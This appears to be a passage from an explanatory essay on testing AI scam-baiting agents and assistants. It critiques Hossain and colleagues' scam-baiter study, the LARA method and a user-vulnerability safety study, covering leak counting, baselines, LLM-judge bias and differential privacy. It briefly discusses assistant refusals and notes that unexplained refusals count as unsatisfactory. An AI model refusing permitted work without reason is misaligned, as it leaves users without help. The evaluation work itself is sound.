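The designer can also compare the cost and benefit of one more turn. If each turn has a one in 10,000 chance of a leak that would cost the user $5,000, it costs the user 50 cents on average. That may be worth paying to keep a scammer away from other people for ten minutes, but probably not to get one more message from a scammer who writes once a week. A turn is also worth less once the scammer has revealed the account.

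Regardless of this calculation, the AI should end the conversation after a run of stalling lines, or if the disclosure budget runs out, the scammer makes a threat, or the scammer turns out to have a real detail that isn't in the record. In the last case, the record is incomplete, so the AI can no longer determine how much it can safely say. If the scam score falls, the AI should stop writing and hand the conversation back to the user with an explanation, because the other person may be innocent.

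The AI can end the conversation without announcing it. Silence or a prepared excuse reveals less than a message explaining that software has protected the user.

An assistant has less reason to end a conversation, because most of its users are honest and may have other questions. It can refuse the dangerous subject for the rest of the conversation and still help with everything else. *MTMCS-Bench* counts a refusal without a clear reason or a safe alternative as unsatisfactory, even when the user's message is suspicious. A refusal also achieves little if the user can open a new chat and start again with an empty record. Keeping a risk estimate for each account would solve this, but the provider would then have to store suspicions about users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. It seems reasonable to do this only for the most serious subjects, such as weapons that could kill thousands of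 people, and to delete the estimate after a fixed period.

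## Testing the whole system

A scorer, a filter and a disclosure budget can each work well alone and still combine badly. For instance, the scam-baiter's harm penalty hardly affects the ranking once its filter has run, and testing the two parts separately wouldn't reveal this. The designer has to test the whole system on new conversations and compare it with simpler systems that might do just as well.

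### Setting up the test

The designer first divides the conversations into three sets: one to train the scorers, one to choose the weights and the threshold, and one for the final test. All turns of a conversation should go in the same set, because they share names, facts and a storyline. Scammers also reuse scripts, so conversations that follow the same script should go in the same set too.

Hossain and colleagues seem to have let their tuning and test sets overlap. They chose their settings on 1,000 conversations from four collections of synthetic dialogue, then tested the AI's replies on every conversation in the same collections. This inflates the results, though probably only slightly, since they tuned only a few numbers this way.

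The test also needs a reliable way to recognise a leak. One option is to invent a user with a private record (an address, a bank, a son's name), put some of those facts in the earlier messages, where a real user's details would be, and give the AI a separate cover identity. Any private fact that reaches the counterpart is then a leak, and a program can count most of them without a judge. The conversations that Hossain and colleagues used don't indicate which details belong to a real person, so their PII scores measure only how much a reply looks like a leak.

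The designer then runs the system with many combinations of weight and threshold, and plots engagement against harm for each. The result from a single setting is not enough to judge a system by, because any system can look safe if its replies are dull enough. One system is better than another if it gets more engagement at the same rate of leaks. Testing on recorded conversations takes little computation, since the designer can generate the drafts once and rerank them for each setting.

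*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* includes a plot of this kind for LARA, its method for deriving the harm weight λ from a cap on expected harm. Average harm exceeded the cap when λ was below its calibrated value, while replies met the cap but lost more helpfulness than necessary when λ was above it.

### Simple rules to beat

Each of the following rules leaves out part of the full system, so comparing them with it shows what that part contributes.

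| Simpler rule | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Rank all drafts, with no filter | Whether the filter prevents leaks |
| Filter, then send the most engaging draft | Whether the harm penalty adds anything |
| Filter, then send a random draft | Whether the ranking adds anything |
| Always send the draft with the lowest harm score | How much engagement the system gains by accepting some risk |

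The harm penalty is the part of the scam-baiter most in doubt. Suppose that two drafts pass the filter, with engagement scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and harm scores between 0 and 0.4. With the recommended weights, the full formula and engagement alone choose different drafts on only about 4% of turns using natural logarithms, or about 8% using base-10 logarithms. A test on 1,000 turns would therefore contain only about 40 to 80 turns where the penalty changes the choice. The designer should have people compare the two replies on those turns, because an average over all 1,000 would make the difference hard to see.

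Hossain and colleagues report none of these four comparisons in the main text or the appendices, so their results can't show whether the utility function does better than picking at random among the drafts that pass.

Hossain and colleagues compared their scam detectors with simpler models, and the simpler models performed better. A BiGRU, a small recurrent neural network of a type older than today's language models, had an F1 of at least 0.998 on all four collections and flagged at most 0.3% of legitimate conversations. MD-Judge, which they rate as the best of their four fine-tuned guard models, had an F1 between 0.83 and 0.97 and flagged up to 32% of legitimate conversations. In their discussion, they nevertheless claim better detection accuracy than standard classifiers.

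The BiGRU may have learned quirks of machine-written dialogue, so it might do much worse on real scams. Some of the other detection figures can't be right. One fine-tuned BERT model, another small language model, reportedly has an F1 of 0.98 but misses 12.4% of scams. Missing that many would limit its F1 to about 0.93, even with no false alarms.

### Worst cases beside averages

An average can hide a rare but severe leak, so the designer should also report the share of conversations with any serious leak, the average harm in the worst 1% of conversations, and the worst transcripts. The transcripts are often the most useful, because they may show that one kind of question causes most of the leaks.

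A clean result also needs a sample size beside it. If the true leak rate is $p$ and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A system can go 100 conversations without a leak and still have a leak rate of 3%. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, the designer needs about 3,000 conversations without a leak.

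### Counterparts who answer back

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the AI reads an existing conversation up to one of the scammer's messages and writes a reply. The test then moves on to the scammer's next message, which answers what the original baiter wrote. If the AI complains about slow internet, the scammer's next message may thank the baiter for sending a form. The test can measure what a reply contains, but not whether it would have kept the scammer talking or led to a more dangerous question.

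A simulated scammer fills part of this gap. The designer gives a language model a scam script and the goal of obtaining the private facts, then lets it talk to the system for perhaps 30 turns. The simulated scammer should be able to reuse tactics that worked in earlier conversations, since a real scammer would. The designer should test every version of the system against the same simulated scammers.

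Simulation is better at finding leaks than at measuring engagement. If a simulated scammer extracts the user's address, a real one probably could too. But a simulated scammer has no other victims to call, so it may continue conversations that a real one would abandon out of boredom. Engagement figures from simulation can be checked against Bajaj and Edwards's field experiment, and shouldn't be given much weight if simulated scammers don't reply most to the strategy that drew the most replies from real ones.

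The only convincing way to test engagement is with live scammers, each randomly assigned to the full system or a simpler rule. The designer should use invented identities and have someone watch each conversation who can stop it. Nobody should connect the system to a real user's chat until it has passed the tests for leaks.

An assistant needs simulated users of both kinds, honest and hostile, so that the test also counts needless refusals.

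### The human study of the scam-baiter

The best evidence for the quality of the scam-baiter's replies comes from human ratings. Hossain and colleagues recruited three annotators, one undergraduate and two graduate students, all with some experience of online safety, moderation or scam detection. After a practice round with a written rubric, the annotators rated replies in 100 conversations from three collections of scam-baiting transcripts. They didn't know which replies came from the fine-tuned MD-Judge and which came from the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3.

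| | MD-Judge | Llama Guard 3 | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism (1–5) | 4.31 | 3.92 | < 0.01 |
| Engagement (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.31 | < 0.01 |
| Effectiveness (1–5) | 4.12 | 3.43 | < 0.01 |
| Safe | 96% | 92% | < 0.05 |

The engagement gap of 0.74 is larger than the standard deviation of either model's ratings, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. These annotators clearly preferred MD-Judge's replies.

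The safety result is weaker. If the percentages refer to conversations, MD-Judge was unsafe in four and Llama Guard 3 in eight. Even if MD-Judge was safe everywhere that Llama Guard 3 was, they differ on only four conversations, and an exact test on the paired results gives a p-value of 0.125. Treating the annotators' verdicts as 300 independent ratings gives about 0.04, which would match the reported figure, but three verdicts on the same conversation aren't independent. Hossain and colleagues don't name the test they used.

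A safety rate of 96% isn't very reassuring either. If the rate is per reply and errors are independent, a ten-reply conversation has a 34% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply.

Hossain and colleagues say that they calculated how well the annotators agreed, and they recommend reporting statistics such as Cohen's κ, but they give no values. This matters most for safety. If two annotators each call 96% of replies safe at random, they will agree about 92% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

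$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the annotators agreed on 95% of replies, κ would be 0.35, well below the 0.75 that Hossain and colleagues give as an example of substantial agreement.

The larger limitation is that the researchers compared only two systems, both their own fine-tuned models, although the abstract describes significant gains over strong baselines. The study did not include an untuned model, a human baiter or a simpler selection rule. It also measured the annotators' impression of engagement, which may differ from a scammer's.

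### The automatic scores

The abstract twice reports engagement of about 0.80, using a different measure each time. One is the DialogRPT score, which mostly reflects whether a reply is relevant. It reached 0.80 on one of the four synthetic dialogue collections but only 0.28 to 0.36 on the remaining three. The other measure, which Hossain and colleagues used in the federated runs, is the formula based on length, vocabulary and question marks.

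Hossain and colleagues also compared the AI with the baiters in 100 existing conversations. Replies from both most often had DialogRPT scores of about 0.40 to 0.45, but the original baiters had more replies between 0.5 and 0.8. The paper presents the AI's narrower range as a sign of reliability, but it could equally mean that the AI rarely wrote an excellent reply.

The AI did better on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2. Its average was usually between 15 and 60, while the original baiters' often exceeded 100. Low perplexity suggests fluent text, but a confused pensioner doesn't necessarily write fluently, and very predictable messages might make a scammer suspicious. The AI's speed might also raise suspicion. In another test, it typically answered in about half a second. Hossain and colleagues describe this as natural, but few people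 can type a sentence that fast.

Another measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of the AI's replies with that of the original baiters' replies. Most conversations had a median score between 0.70 and 0.78. It's hard to tell whether that is high without the score for a randomly chosen reply. In one of the three collections, Bajaj and Edwards's, ChatGPT or a template system wrote the replies, although the paper calls the original baiters human.

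For conversations of more than ten turns, the next table shows each model's average scores and how many turns it continued without exceeding the harm threshold.

| Model | Turns | Engagement | PII risk | Scam risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7 ± 2 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.39 ± 9.19 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 9 ± 0 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.11 ± 6.11 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 ± 2 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.92 ± 0.06 |
| MD-Judge | 9 ± 1 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.53 ± 4.04 |

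Two of the average PII risks are above the filter's limit of 0.4, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The scam-risk column has a similar problem. One of the figures after the ± signs is 9.19, but these figures are probably standard deviations, which can't exceed 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. In another test, Llama Guard 2 averaged 1.1 for engagement in one group of conversations, on a scale that ends at 1. The preprint by Hossain and colleagues contains the same values, so they aren't printing errors in the journal. As with the average of 36.4, the likely cause is that scores outside the scale went unchecked.

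Llama Guard 2's count of 9 ± 0 is also odd. If every conversation ended after exactly nine turns, the test may have capped them at nine, in which case the count is weak evidence of how long the model could have continued safely.

The automatic scores also conflict with the human study. The annotators judged MD-Judge safer than Llama Guard 3, but MD-Judge had the higher average PII risk, at 0.57 compared with 0.38. The two tests used different samples, and safety covers more than privacy, so both results could be right. But a designer with only the automatic scores would have picked Llama Guard 3 as safer.

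As another check on the scores, Hossain and colleagues had each guard model label 1,200 conversations as safe or unsafe and score them for engagement, PII risk and scam risk. Unsafe conversations mostly had higher scores, which the researchers take as support for the method. But each model produced both its labels and its scores, so the agreement shows that the model is consistent, not that its scores are accurate. Even that consistency was incomplete, since the original Llama Guard gave safe conversations a higher average PII risk (0.12) than any group of unsafe ones (0.04 at most).

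### The federated runs

Hossain and colleagues also tested the system's federated learning by simulating ten devices, each with its own conversations, over 30 rounds of training. They ran the simulation without added noise and with noise multipliers of 0.1 and 0.8. A higher multiplier means more noise and stronger differential privacy.

| Noise multiplier | Engagement, round 5 → 30 | Scam risk, round 5 → 30 | PII risk, round 5 → 30 |
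|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 → 0.805 | 0.542 → 0.541 | 0.0050 → 0.0052 |
| 0.1 | 0.798 → 0.800 | 0.500 → 0.500 | 0.0074 → 0.0074 |
| 0.8 | 0.701 → 0.797 | 0.541 → 0.542 | 0.0064 → 0.0085 |

Engagement stayed near 0.80, except that it was lower early on in the run with the most noise, and PII risk never exceeded 0.0085. Added noise made little difference by the end. These results are reasonable evidence that federated training didn't break the model, but weaker evidence that the model learned anything, because the scores hardly changed after round 5 and the table has no starting values.

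The PII figures are the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The runs started from the fine-tuned MD-Judge, whose average PII risk on longer conversations was 0.57, over 60 times the highest federated figure. Most of the gap probably comes from using a different scorer. Hossain and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for all five measures in the federated test, but they define only novelty, relevance and engagement there. They also name Llama Guard 3, not MD-Judge, as the model in the federated evaluation in the appendices.

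The claim that the test conversations were new to every device is also doubtful. On a literal reading, each of the ten devices received a separate 10% of the four main collections. That would leave nothing for the further 2%, unseen by any device, that each round is said to have added.

The comparison between noise levels is also confounded. The runs without noise stored the model's weights in a compressed 4-bit form, while the noisy runs used uncompressed weights and a different batch size. The more precise weights could therefore have offset any loss of quality from the noise.

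The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on ε, which Hossain and colleagues say they calculated for every round but don't report. They call the setting with a noise multiplier of 0.1 especially suitable for deployment because of its strong privacy guarantees. At that setting, the standard formula for this kind of noise gives an ε of about 90 for a single training step that uses a given conversation, if the guarantee may fail with a probability of one in 100,000. Including that conversation could then change the probability of a given result by a factor of $e^{90}$, or about $10^{39}$. Choosing training examples at random lowers ε slightly, and repeating the step raises it. The noise might still hinder some attacks, but the formal guarantee offers almost no protection.

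At a multiplier of 0.8, one such step has an ε of about 6, and random selection helps much more. The paper omits details that determine whether the final guarantee is useful.

### One judge for two objectives

Many tests use a language model as the judge because human raters are slow and expensive. This is risky when the test measures a trade-off between two qualities, because a single overall impression may influence the judge's ratings of both.

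Chittepu and colleagues found signs of this in their tests of LARA. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73 across methods and values of λ, compared with 0.13 for scores from separate reward and cost models. One rating therefore accounted for about half of the variation in the other under GPT-4o-mini ($0.73^2 \approx 0.53$), but less than 2% under the separate models.

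The effect can reverse a comparison. In the running example, the leaking draft, which hints at bank details, has an engagement of 0.9 and a safety (1 − H) of 0.5. The dull draft has 0.1 and 0.9. A judge that rates each quality as the average of the two gives the leaking draft 0.7 for safety and the dull draft 0.5, so it ranks the leaking draft as safer.

Chittepu and colleagues recommend using the separate models to assess the trade-off, and argue that GPT-4o-mini's weak response to λ isn't evidence against LARA. That may be right, but a high correlation doesn't prove that a judge has failed to distinguish two qualities, because some methods might be better at both. The separate models also come from the same line of research as the data used to train LARA's scorers, so they may share some of those scorers' errors and make LARA look better than it is.

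Human ratings of a few hundred replies would help to show whether the judge is merging the two qualities. A correlation near 0.1 in people's ratings and 0.7 in the judge's ratings of the same replies would mean that it is. The sample should include plenty of drafts that are good on one objective and bad on the other. Asking for each rating in a separate request also helps. Hossain and colleagues have the judge rate engagement and PII risk in the same answer, which makes it easier for one rating to influence the other.

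A score can improve while the quality it is meant to measure does not. *EvalSafetyGap* (Uluırmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys this problem across benchmark scores, reward models and safety metrics. The risk is especially high when a system selects replies by score, so the final judge should differ from every scorer used in the selection.

### When safety depends on the user

Even a judge that separates the objectives can misjudge harm if it doesn't know who is at risk. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safe for Whom?* with ordinary questions about health and money. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, and had OpenAI's o3 rate each answer's safety from 1 to 7. In one condition o3 rated the answer for a generic user, and in the other it also saw a profile of a particular user. Someone with professional experience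 in healthcare or financial advice wrote each profile.

For users with low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 to 6 with the profile and about 5 without it. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with heavy debts, a chronic illness and little support, the same answers fell from 5 (safe) without the profile to 3 (somewhat unsafe) with it.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each prompt so that the models could adapt their answers. They chose either the facts users said they would be most likely to mention or the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the two kinds of rating.

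The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's ratings against a large set of human ratings, and a model that has just read about someone's debts and illness may lower its scores too readily. They treat the consistent pattern across three models and two subjects as some evidence that o3 is a reliable judge. But o3 rated all the answers, so a bias in o3 would produce the same consistency.

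For a scam-baiter, the profile should include the user's circumstances as well as their private facts. The reply "I'm home alone all week" reveals no account number, and it may do little harm if the user lives far from the scammer and has family nearby. It is much more dangerous for an isolated person whose address the scammer already has. A judge or human annotator who sees only the reply will score both cases the same.

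### A checklist

These questions cover most of what a reader needs to ask about a system of this kind:

- Did the designers choose the weights and threshold on different conversations from those in the final test?
- Does the full system beat a filter followed by the most engaging draft, or by a random one?
- Do the results cover a range of settings, so that systems can be compared at the same level of harm?
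- How many conversations contained a serious leak, out of how many, and what happened in the worst one?
- Could the counterpart react to the replies and change tactics?
- Did the judges know which details were real and whom a leak would hurt?
- Did someone other than the system's own scorers rate each objective separately, and how well did the raters agree?
- Do all the scores fall within their scales, and do the replies sent respect the stated limit?
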